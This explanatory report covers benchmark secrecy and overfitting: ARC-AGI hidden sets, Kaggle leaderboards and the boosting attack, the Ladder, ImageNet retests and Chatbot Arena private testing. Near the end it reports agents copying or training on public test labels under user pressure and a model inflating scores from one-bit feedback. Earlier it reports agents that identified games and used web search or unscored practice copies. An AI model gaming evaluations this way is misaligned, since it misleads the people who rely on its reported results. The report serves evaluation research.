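ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that entrants see their scores on the semi-private set during a contest, while scores on the private set decide the final ranking. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries.

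The semi-private set is also a compromise that allows ARC Prize to test the strongest models. Many of these run only on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles through an API, and the developers could record the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues accept that this carries some risk of leakage.

For the fully private puzzles, entrants instead submit their program to be run on the test. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the program runs without internet access on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours. Within those limits, an open model with 27 billion parameters can produce about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per test grid. These best-protected puzzles can therefore only test models that fit on this hardware and whose weights the entrant can hand over.

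| | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | 25 | 55 | 55 |

### Training on lookalikes

Hiding puzzles does little good if developers can make millions of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third benchmark, describes how they could. A developer asks a language model to invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, and a program rejects the wrong solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, then repeats the process with the improved model. After enough rounds, the model has practised on puzzles similar to almost all of those in a hidden set of the same kind, without having seen any puzzle in that set.

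*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) notes that one published set of puzzle generators builds all 400 training rules of the first ARC-AGI from a library of 160 basic functions. If each rule applied two of these functions in order, there would be 25,600 possible rules, and a million random puzzles would cover each one about 39 times. With three functions, there would be about 4.1 million rules, and a million puzzles would still cover about a fifth of them. Real rules can be more complicated, but a model may also learn from puzzles whose rules are similar but not identical.

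Lenton and colleagues measured this kind of benefit on a small scale. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate a stronger one on 200 puzzles that used 25 different rules, then tested it on 100 puzzles with new rules. The trained model solved between 47 and 52. The untrained model solved 18 with the same harness (the code, prompts and tools around a model) and 31 in a simpler set-up. Part of the gain came from learning to use the harness, but the model also improved at ARC puzzles in general. A system that stored a program for each rule in its earlier puzzles did much better when those rules came back, but gained almost nothing on new ones.

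Some entrants openly train on generated puzzles, including NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest with a score of 24% on the private set. There is less evidence about the leading developers' models. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or its colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. A random guess at two different colours out of ten would get both right about once in 90 tries, so the model had probably already learned the colour code.

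This shows that Gemini 3 had learned ARC-AGI's format, but not how. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so it could have learned the colours from ordinary web text, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the exposure may have been incidental. The source the paper cites for the quotation is a collection of runs on public puzzles, so the quotation is not evidence that hidden ones leaked. Knowing the colours is also not enough to solve a puzzle. Measuring how much lookalikes raised the model's score would require comparing versions trained with and without them.

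### A small gap between public and hidden scores

A system that has overfitted to the public puzzles should score lower on hidden puzzles of equal difficulty. ARC-AGI-2 allows this comparison because its organisers calibrated the evaluation sets to be about equally hard.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from several language models, which work from text, from images or by writing code. Three further model runs compare the reasoning behind the answers and choose two to submit, the number ARC-AGI allows. Land tuned the mix of methods and other settings on the public evaluation puzzles, which could easily have led to overfitting. But the score dropped only slightly, from 76.1% on those puzzles to 72.9% when ARC Prize ran the solver on the semi-private set.

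Land suggests three reasons for the drop of about three points. The first is the normal loss expected on new puzzles. The other two are unrelated to overfitting. ARC Prize used a mode in which OpenAI does not retain data, and this mode disabled tools, so the solver couldn't run and debug its code as it had on the public set. OpenAI's API was also unreliable during the test.

With only 120 puzzles in each set, though, the true drop could be larger than the measured one. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 5.6 points, so the results are compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of about 14 points.

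A small gap between the two scores is also not evidence against training on similar puzzles. If the models in Land's solver had been trained on millions of ARC-style puzzles, both scores would have risen and the gap could have stayed just as small.

### Games that differ in kind

ARC Prize therefore made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 a different kind of game from the public ones. In every game, the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. It can take up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell, and must discover the rules and goal by playing.

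The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level it completes, the agent receives

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number taken by a typical person among those who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25% for the level. Agents can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the human baseline, but their score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. A score of 30% can therefore mean that an agent finished few levels, or that it finished many of them inefficiently.

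The 25 public games only demonstrate the format and are easier than the 110 hidden games. The hidden games cover a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap, and require players to combine more of what they have learned. Even a million variations on the public games would miss many of the ideas in the hidden ones.

The designers also had a practical test for whether two games were too similar. If a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games probably shared too much.

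Even so, all 135 games have the same type of screen and controls, and none uses words, numbers or cultural symbols. The engine that runs them is public. Developers can therefore make training games in the right format and try to guess the hidden mechanics, though they can no longer get those mechanics by copying the public games.

Making the hidden games harder also makes a gap between public and hidden scores difficult to interpret. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize attributes the difference to the public games being easier. Overfitting could also contribute, and the two scores alone can't separate its effect from that of difficulty.

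### Overfitting to a game and to a genre

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. In task-specific overfitting, developers build or adjust an agent using knowledge of certain games, then test it on the same games. In domain-specific overfitting, they prepare it for ARC-AGI-3 games in general by training it on similar games or putting suitable strategies into its harness. Keeping the games hidden prevents task-specific overfitting but only makes domain-specific overfitting harder.

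To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from people. The games are deterministic, so the same moves always give the same result. The program has no ability to play, so it would be useless in any other game.

ARC Prize also tested how well harnesses carry over to new games. It hired researchers to build general harnesses while they had access to only three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search its record of earlier moves. With it, the model solved the three original games in about as many actions as people needed. It also raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of TR87, another game, from 0% to 97.1%. On the game BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without the harness.

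*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness's performance on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The two examples, TR87 and BP35, don't quite support that, because neither was among the three games the researchers worked with. The harness transferred extremely well to one of them and not at all to the other. Average scores for the three familiar games and the 22 unfamiliar ones would be better evidence.

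The result for TR87 shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and control the game well enough to win. Without the harness, it may have failed because it couldn't keep track of what had happened so far. A 0% score may therefore reflect the software around the model as much as the model's reasoning.

### Near-perfect scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best official score was 0.5%. By the summer, outside researchers' agents scored close to 100% on the public games. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent that kept files about each game and could write programs to analyse it. In one version, the agent also had to write a simulation of the game and check it against everything it had observed. This version completed all 183 public levels and scored about 99%.

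Rodionov took precautions because the games were public. In earlier tests, the set-up had revealed enough information for an agent to identify the game, search the web or open a second copy to practise on without being scored. The new set-up removed the games' names, blocked web search and refused to start second copies. But GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did, so its training data might have included them, and it could still recognise one from its appearance. Rodionov therefore treats the scores as evidence about the public set only.

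*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a similar result for another harness, Kepler, which scored 100% on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. The score came from final replays, after Kepler's developer had worked on the same games. An earlier perfect run didn't count because the games' source code had leaked to the agent.

The table compares such results with ARC Prize's own. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal set-up and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The last column shows the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the harness. For OpenAI's models, the first two columns refer to the Sol version of GPT-5.6 and the Astra versions of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

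| Model | Public games, outside harness | Semi-private games, Standard harness | Score listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 99% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 100% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September) | – | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | – | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | – | 65.1% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | – | 70.3% | 100% |

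The two scores in the first row come from different set-ups, so the 91-point gap can't be attributed to hidden games alone. Rodionov's agent had a shell, Python, files that lasted throughout a game and up to 1,500 actions per level. In the official test, the model had none of these tools, and ARC Prize stopped it after five times the human median number of actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness also discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued for settings that keep the reasoning and summarise older material, while ARC Prize defended a standard set-up as the fairest comparison.

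By September, ARC Prize was reporting results for both approaches. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features each developer designed for its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter on the same semi-private games. At a lower effort setting, it reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which matches the 99.95% in the table.

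These scores show that current models can efficiently solve games that ARC Prize never published. At the highest effort, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which it couldn't have done by replaying memorised public solutions.

Preparation for the genre is harder to rule out. ARC Prize intends its official scores for systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Astra wrote compact notes on each game's objects, rules and plans as it played, which suggests it was working out the mechanics, but a model trained on many similar games might learn to do the same.

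In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored similarly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (83.9% and 81.7%) but very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 games (72.4% and 2.6%). Sonnet's lead on the games could come from training on similar games, better general training as an agent, or a better harness. A test with hidden games in an entirely different format would help separate these explanations, because practice with ARC-style grids would be less useful there.

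### What API testing exposes

Every official test of a closed model sends semi-private games through the model developer's servers. Between July and November 2026, ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 releases from eight developers. Some releases needed many runs. ARC Prize published scores for 12 combinations of harness and reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra alone.

A developer can agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize can't check from outside whether it complies. This precaution can also change the result, as it did when Land's solver lost its tools. ARC Prize states that its donors, which include AI labs, get no privileged access to the hidden sets, but a lab still receives the games when its model is tested.

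ARC Prize could check for a leak by setting aside a few new games of matched difficulty, sending them to the model once and then retiring them. A much lower score on those games than on the semi-private ones would suggest a leak. Comparing a closed model's scores on the semi-private and fully private games would expose the private games too.

### What outsiders can't test

Secrecy also makes it harder for independent researchers to study their own systems. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) uses the 400 public evaluation puzzles because ARC Prize doesn't offer semi-private tests for arbitrary experiments. The researchers also chose their main settings using those puzzles and warn that their scores may be too high. They argue that comparisons between their own harnesses remain useful because any advantage from familiar puzzles affects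 all of them, but this holds only if no harness benefits from it more than the others.

Testing everyone would be expensive for ARC Prize, since a single run of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. Even researchers who get an official score learn little about why their system failed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set and gives a single overall score for the hidden games. This protects the hidden games but prevents researchers from seeing which ones their system failed. Land had no access to the semi-private logs, so he based his detailed analysis on the public run.

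Some groups make their own substitutes for the hidden games. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) uses 20 unpublished families of ARC-AGI-3-style games as its main test, and reports the 25 public games separately because language models may already have been exposed to them. Lenton and colleagues, who had no access to the hidden test, built substitutes to use in Continual-ARC, which tests whether a system keeps learning over a long series of tasks. They also keep 50 private rules for checking other people's submissions, and run the submitted code themselves.

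A substitute may not measure the same thing as the original. Ten people tried each candidate game for ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them solved completely. AI agents wrote the private rules for Continual-ARC, and no person has tried them. Scores on different groups' substitutes also aren't comparable, so two researchers with similar agents can't tell whose is better.

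### Releasing a representative sample

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 simplified versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. It releases 10% of the games, along with recordings of people playing them, and keeps the rest as a private test set. The public games are about as hard as the full set, and models do about equally well on both. ARC Prize releases a larger share, 25 of its 135 games, but deliberately makes them unrepresentative.

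An outsider can therefore use the public games to estimate how an agent would do on the hidden games, although ten games give only a rough estimate. If an agent did much better on the public games than on the hidden ones, overfitting would be a more likely explanation than it is in ARC-AGI-3.

However, the similarity makes lookalike games more useful for training. Ying and colleagues describe how a language model, with automatic checks and feedback from a human player, turns a popular game into a test game in about 30 minutes. A developer could follow the same steps, using the same app charts, and train on the resulting games. The researchers plan to keep adding games, which will help against memorisation but less against practice on the same type of game.

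Their private games are not fully private in ARC Prize's sense either. Closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played all 100 games in the first evaluation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written the games' original code, so it had passed through Anthropic's system before the benchmark existed.

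## Kaggle: many submissions against one hidden test set

Kaggle has hosted online data-science competitions since 2010, and a typical one has two leaderboards. The organisers publish a training set with the correct answers, called labels, and a test set without them. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set, which Kaggle has split at random into two parts without telling them which questions are in which part. The public leaderboard shows scores on one part straight away. The private leaderboard, which decides the final ranking, uses scores on the other part and stays hidden until the competition ends.

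The private leaderboard protects the final ranking because teams can't tune their submissions to scores they haven't seen. The public leaderboard is open to adaptive overfitting even though its labels are hidden, since teams see a score after each submission. *The Ladder* explains that Kaggle mainly deals with this by limiting how often teams can submit. A benchmark with one hidden test set and no private leaderboard is open to the same overfitting.

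### When earlier scores shape later submissions

Suppose a hidden test set has n yes-or-no questions, drawn at random from all questions of that kind. Let acc_S(f) be the share that model f gets right on the test set, and acc_D(f) the share it would get right over all such questions. Reusing the test set can open up a difference between them, called the adaptivity gap:

gap = acc_S(f) − acc_D(f)

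If an entrant chooses k models before seeing any scores, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off those scores can be:

Pr(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 questions and 700 models, there is a 95% chance that every score is within about 2.3 percentage points of its true value. The margin grows very slowly with the number of models, and even a million would widen it only to about 3 points.

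This calculation no longer holds when the entrant uses earlier scores to choose the next model, and the scores can then be much less accurate.

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt demonstrated this with an attack that requires no skill at the task. Suppose the correct answers are coin flips, so nobody can really do better than 50%. A slightly stronger version of their attack has three steps:

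1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random. With 10,000 labels, most will score within half a point of 50%.
2. Flip every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, so that it scores above 50% by the same amount. (Blum and Hardt discard these sheets instead.)
3. Answer each question with the majority vote of all the sheets.

After the second step, a sheet gets each public question right with an average probability of ½ + δ, where δ = 1/√(2πn). With 10,000 labels, that is only 50.4%. But the number of correct votes on a question now averages kδ more than half, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is therefore right with probability Φ(2δ√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For k well below n, this is approximately

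½ + (1/π) · √(k/n)

The table shows the expected public scores with 10,000 labels. The true accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 700 | 51.6% | 58.4% |
| 2,500 | 51.7% | 65.5% |

Picking the luckiest sheet gains very little. Combining the sheets gains much more, because the vote uses what every score revealed.

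Blum and Hardt tried their version of the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted for the public leaderboard. The final answer sheet scored clearly better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000. Moderate rounding doesn't stop the attack. Their proof holds even if each score is off by up to 1/√n, which is one percentage point with 10,000 labels.

### Releasing only clear improvements

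The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, works with error rates, so lower is better. The host chooses a step size η and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate its error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the last posted score by more than η, post it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, post the old score again.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the posted score is 0.30. A submission with an error rate of 0.295 gets 0.30 again, so the entrant can't tell it from a much worse one. A submission with an error rate of 0.287 gets 0.29.

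With 10,000 labels and this step size, the posted score would usually change at most once after the first of 700 random sheets. An entrant using the boosting attack would therefore have almost nothing to base a vote on.

The general guarantee comes from counting. An error rate can't fall by more than 0.01 more than 100 times, however many submissions an entrant makes. That limits the number of different score histories the entrant could see, and so the number of models that could result from them. Blum and Hardt apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of those models at once. They show that, with high probability, the posted score stays close to the true error rate of the best submission so far, with a maximum error of order

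(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for a test set of ordinary size. With 10,000 labels and 700 submissions, the theorem guarantees only that the posted score is within about 16 points of the true score, a margin larger than the boosting attack's gain without the Ladder. The guarantee is more useful when there are many submissions. A million submissions would raise the limit to only about 19 points, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard an entrant could recover every label with 10,001 submissions by changing one answer at a time.

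In practice, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size by checking whether each improvement is larger than the likely random error. Under the boosting attack, its scores were off by no more than expected from the best of k random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little to disturb an accurate ranking, but not whether it would correct one distorted by overfitting.

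The protection weakens if an entrant has several accounts, because each account can receive its own scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels the host needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can also overfit severely when the test set is small.

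Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed a more general tool, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). An analyst can ask for the average of any quantity, such as a model's error rate, and the tool compares the average on the training data with the average on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. Otherwise, it returns the hidden value with random noise added. The analyst gets an estimate for every question, while the Ladder gives useful scores only for submissions that set a new record.

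### Old models, new images

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much overfitting had resulted from researchers testing image classifiers on the same images for years. They made new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images) by repeating the original selection process as closely as they could. They then ran models from a decade of research on both the old and new images.

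| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the original images | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The better models generally lost less accuracy on the new images, and the rankings hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the original images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. This pattern doesn't fit overfitting, which should have hurt later models the most because their developers had more earlier scores to learn from.

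Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They had asked online workers which photos matched each label, and small changes in how they used the answers had a large effect on accuracy. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when they chose the photos selected by the most workers, but 11.8 points lower when they matched the original set's selection rates. They could not rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Separating that effect from harder images would require two test sets drawn at random from the same collection, which Kaggle's leaderboards provide.

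### 120 Kaggle competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Entrants had seen only the public scores, so if overfitting were widespread, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off.

In most of the competitions, the two scores rose together. One competition had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test examples, and its scores matched closely even among the top 10% of entries. If one team had made that many submissions to a test with random yes-or-no answers, the boosting attack would have raised its public score to about 62%.

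The researchers looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In five, public scores were noticeably higher than private ones on average, but each gap had a likely cause other than overfitting. One competition had not split its data at random, one had data from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer. Among the top entries in the other competitions, any overfitting usually amounted to less than one percentage point. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

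Even small effects can matter to an individual entrant. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Kaggle competitor describes a submission that scored 0.844 on the public leaderboard and 0.860 on the private one, and a rival model that scored 0.856 and 0.832. Anyone choosing between them by public score would have picked the one with the lower private score. Chance could explain a gap of this size, though, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together.

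Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting test-set reuse makes results more reliable. Their data can't answer this, because Kaggle generally limited submissions and there was no comparison group without limits. Entrants also had a reason not to overfit, since only the private score counted at the end. A company that advertises its score on a benchmark's only leaderboard has no such reason.

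### Why reuse did so little damage

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers behave like the Ladder without meaning to. If they change their approach only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, they ignore most of the information in the scores. Recht and colleagues add that the models people submit may be too similar to one another to overfit a test set. The neural networks in their study made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10.

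Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that successful methods have short descriptions, such as a standard network with a familiar optimiser and a few unusual settings. The number of short descriptions is limited, so few models are available for overfitting. By the earlier calculation, even with a million possible methods, every score on 10,000 labels would be within about 3 points of its true value.

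How much a score reveals also depends on the form of the answers. The boosting attack can exploit random guesses at yes-or-no questions because about half of them are right. Random guesses at an ARC-AGI grid almost always fail, so the roughly 10,000 scores that entrants received on the first ARC-AGI's private puzzles revealed less than the formula predicts.

Allouah and Duchi show that the Ladder explanation may fail when a benchmark has many tasks. Many benchmarks for language models report scores on several tasks, and users weight those tasks differently. A submission that is mediocre overall can still be the best under some weighting, so its score provides new information. With a fixed number of tasks, the test set needs to grow only with log k to keep the best scores accurate. But once the number of tasks is proportional to log k, the test set must grow with √k, and the Ladder's advantage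 disappears.

They tested this with a version of the boosting attack on data from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router that randomly sent each prompt to one of two models, and the final router followed a majority vote. In one setting, the host released a score only when it set a new overall record. In the other, the host released a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

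| | Only overall records | Task scores of undominated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation exceeded in one trial in ten | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones | 49% of trials | 95% of trials |

These are averages over the four benchmarks, and the attacker had up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes similar damage.

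### Thirty accounts

A limit on submissions works only if the host can tell who is submitting. In June 2015, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions to the test server for ImageNet's annual challenge in under six months. The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions over five days in March.

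The organisers said a team could gain from this by picking the best of many near-identical models, or by using the test scores to decide what to develop next. They called the first advantage "small but potentially significant". They told the team its results were not directly comparable with other groups' and asked it not to submit for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper.

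The notice gives no estimate of how much the extra submissions raised the score. The case is therefore good evidence that a well-resourced team can get around a submission limit, but not that this team overfitted badly. AH2AC2's limit on official games also depends on recognising an entrant who registers twice.

### An agent contest where the rankings came apart

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. In the planning track, entrants improved the prompts an agent used to plan its work. In the execution track, they improved the code that carried out a fixed plan. Every entry ran on the same language model, Llama 3 70B.

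Teams could make up to 50 attempts. They received scores on 11 scenarios from a published collection, and the organisers then ran each team's best-scoring entry on 11 hidden scenarios with new types of equipment.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Correlation between public and hidden rankings | 0.69 | −0.13 |

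A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The leader on the public execution scenarios fell from 72.7 to 45.5, while two other teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance".

The evidence for that is weak. Each scenario was worth about 9 points, so the leader's fall equals a difference of three scenarios. If an agent truly succeeds 55% of the time, its score on each set would have a standard error of about 15 points. With only 13 entries, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.6 and 0.5.

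Overfitting is also a poor explanation for the execution results, because it would have lowered the average hidden score, which barely changed. It fits the planning results better, where the average fell by 11 points, but that drop could also come from the unfamiliar equipment in the hidden scenarios or from choosing each team's best public entry, which favoured lucky ones. The clearest lesson is that 11 scenarios are too few to rank agents reliably, even without overfitting.

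The scoring rules also gave teams a reason to overfit. Public scores made up 60% of the result in each track and hidden scores only 30%, whereas Kaggle does not count the public score in its final ranking. Every member had to enrol separately, so more than half the registered teams listed several usernames, and the platform's records did not show which submissions came from the same team.

### Agents that can submit all day

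The 2019 studies covered people, who need time to think of each new submission. An AI agent can work through hundreds of ideas without a break. The boosting attack needs about 250 submissions of random answers to raise a public score by 5 points on a test set with 10,000 yes-or-no labels.

So far, agents that see only their scores seem to behave much like people. Bertran and colleagues had Claude Opus agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. The agents tried up to several hundred versions per task and saw their validation scores, but not the validation data. Results on a separate test set, whose scores the agents never saw, closely tracked the validation scores throughout.

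The researchers then replaced each score with a single bit showing whether the new model had beaten the best so far. The agents did just as well or slightly better on all eight tasks, so they had hardly needed the full scores. To test whether good methods can be described briefly, the researchers also summarised the agents' methods in prompts of at most 32 tokens. New agents given only the prompt and the training data beat or came close to the original result in 38 of 41 cases.

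But when the agents could see the validation examples and were told to raise the score by any means, their validation results in 38 of 102 cases were more than 10% better than their results on the unseen test set.

Agents sometimes exploit test labels without being explicitly told to. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had the public test labels in their working folders while a simulated user kept asking for a higher score. In 403 of 1,326 runs, an agent used the labels as a shortcut, usually by copying them or training on them. More capable models tended to do this more often, but the newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the pattern may not hold for current models. Under stronger pressure from the user, the shortcuts appeared earlier, at round 4 on average instead of round 20. In a separate test, explicitly telling agents not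 to exploit the labels reduced the share of runs that did so from 100% to 8.3%. Hiding the labels would have prevented both of the main shortcuts, so these results support keeping labels secret more than they support limiting submissions.

Poor measurement can look like overfitting by agents. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on old Kaggle competitions. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average leaderboard position was the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72 hours. When the researchers fixed the validation data, hid its labels and did the scoring themselves, the average was the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours. Choosing the final entry with data not used in the search made little further difference, so the agents had not overfitted much to their hidden scores. The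 researchers warn that this could change as agents get more computing power.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) is less reassuring. It argues that even one bit of feedback per attempt can let a language model inflate its score, and reports that a model found ways to do this without being told to game the test. This doesn't contradict Bertran and colleagues, who used at least 5,000 validation examples per task and capped their one-bit guarantee at 50 attempts. The possible inflation grows with more feedback and shrinks with a larger test set, so the risk is highest in a long search on a small benchmark.

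*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies agents that modify themselves and use the same benchmark to decide which changes to keep. Some common selection methods kept many changes that did not help on new data. A very cautious method kept only 1.3 changes per run and improved true performance by 2.4 points. The paper's proposed method, REUSE, improved it by 7.0 points with almost no score inflation.

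Enlarging the test set is not a practical defense on its own against automated entrants that submit many times. To hold the boosting attack's gain below one point, a host that reports every score would need about 1,000 labels per submission, or 10 million labels for an agent that submits 10,000 times. Keeping back a private set, as Kaggle does, takes far fewer labels, and the host can measure the inflation directly by comparing public and private scores.

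## Chatbot Arena: private trials and selective publication

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking members of the public which of two answers they prefer. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. Users write their own prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak. But a developer can test many versions of an unreleased model in private, see their ratings, and then decide which one to release.

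### From votes to ratings

A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength π and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site gives models the strength scores that best fit all the votes. Beating a strong model therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models that have never been paired can still be compared through shared opponents. Arena's *FAQ* compares these scores to chess ratings. On a chess-style scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of decisive votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

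The 2024 policy of LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, allowed developers to enter unreleased models under codenames (LMSYS, 2024). LMSYS kept each model on the site until its rating settled or the developer withdrew it, then gave the developer the result privately. Only publicly available models could appear on the leaderboard. The policy didn't specify whether a developer could test several versions at once.

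### Twenty-seven versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were doing so. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they found 27 private models from Meta, all tested in March, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Google had ten. Meta had 43 when the separate leaderboard for models that handle images was included. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

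Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and that Cohere's four private models in the sample were part of their study.

### How much luck can add

Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions, and the luck of the votes gives each rating an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The highest rating is below a given value only if all N are, so its expected lead over the true rating is

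lead = s · ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ is the normal density and Φ, as before, its cumulative distribution.

| Versions tested | Expected lead of the best | If s is 5 points | If s is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.03s | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 11 | 25 |

The value of s depends mainly on the number of votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an s of about 5. Singh and colleagues' own tests had wider margins of error, roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, s was about 11.

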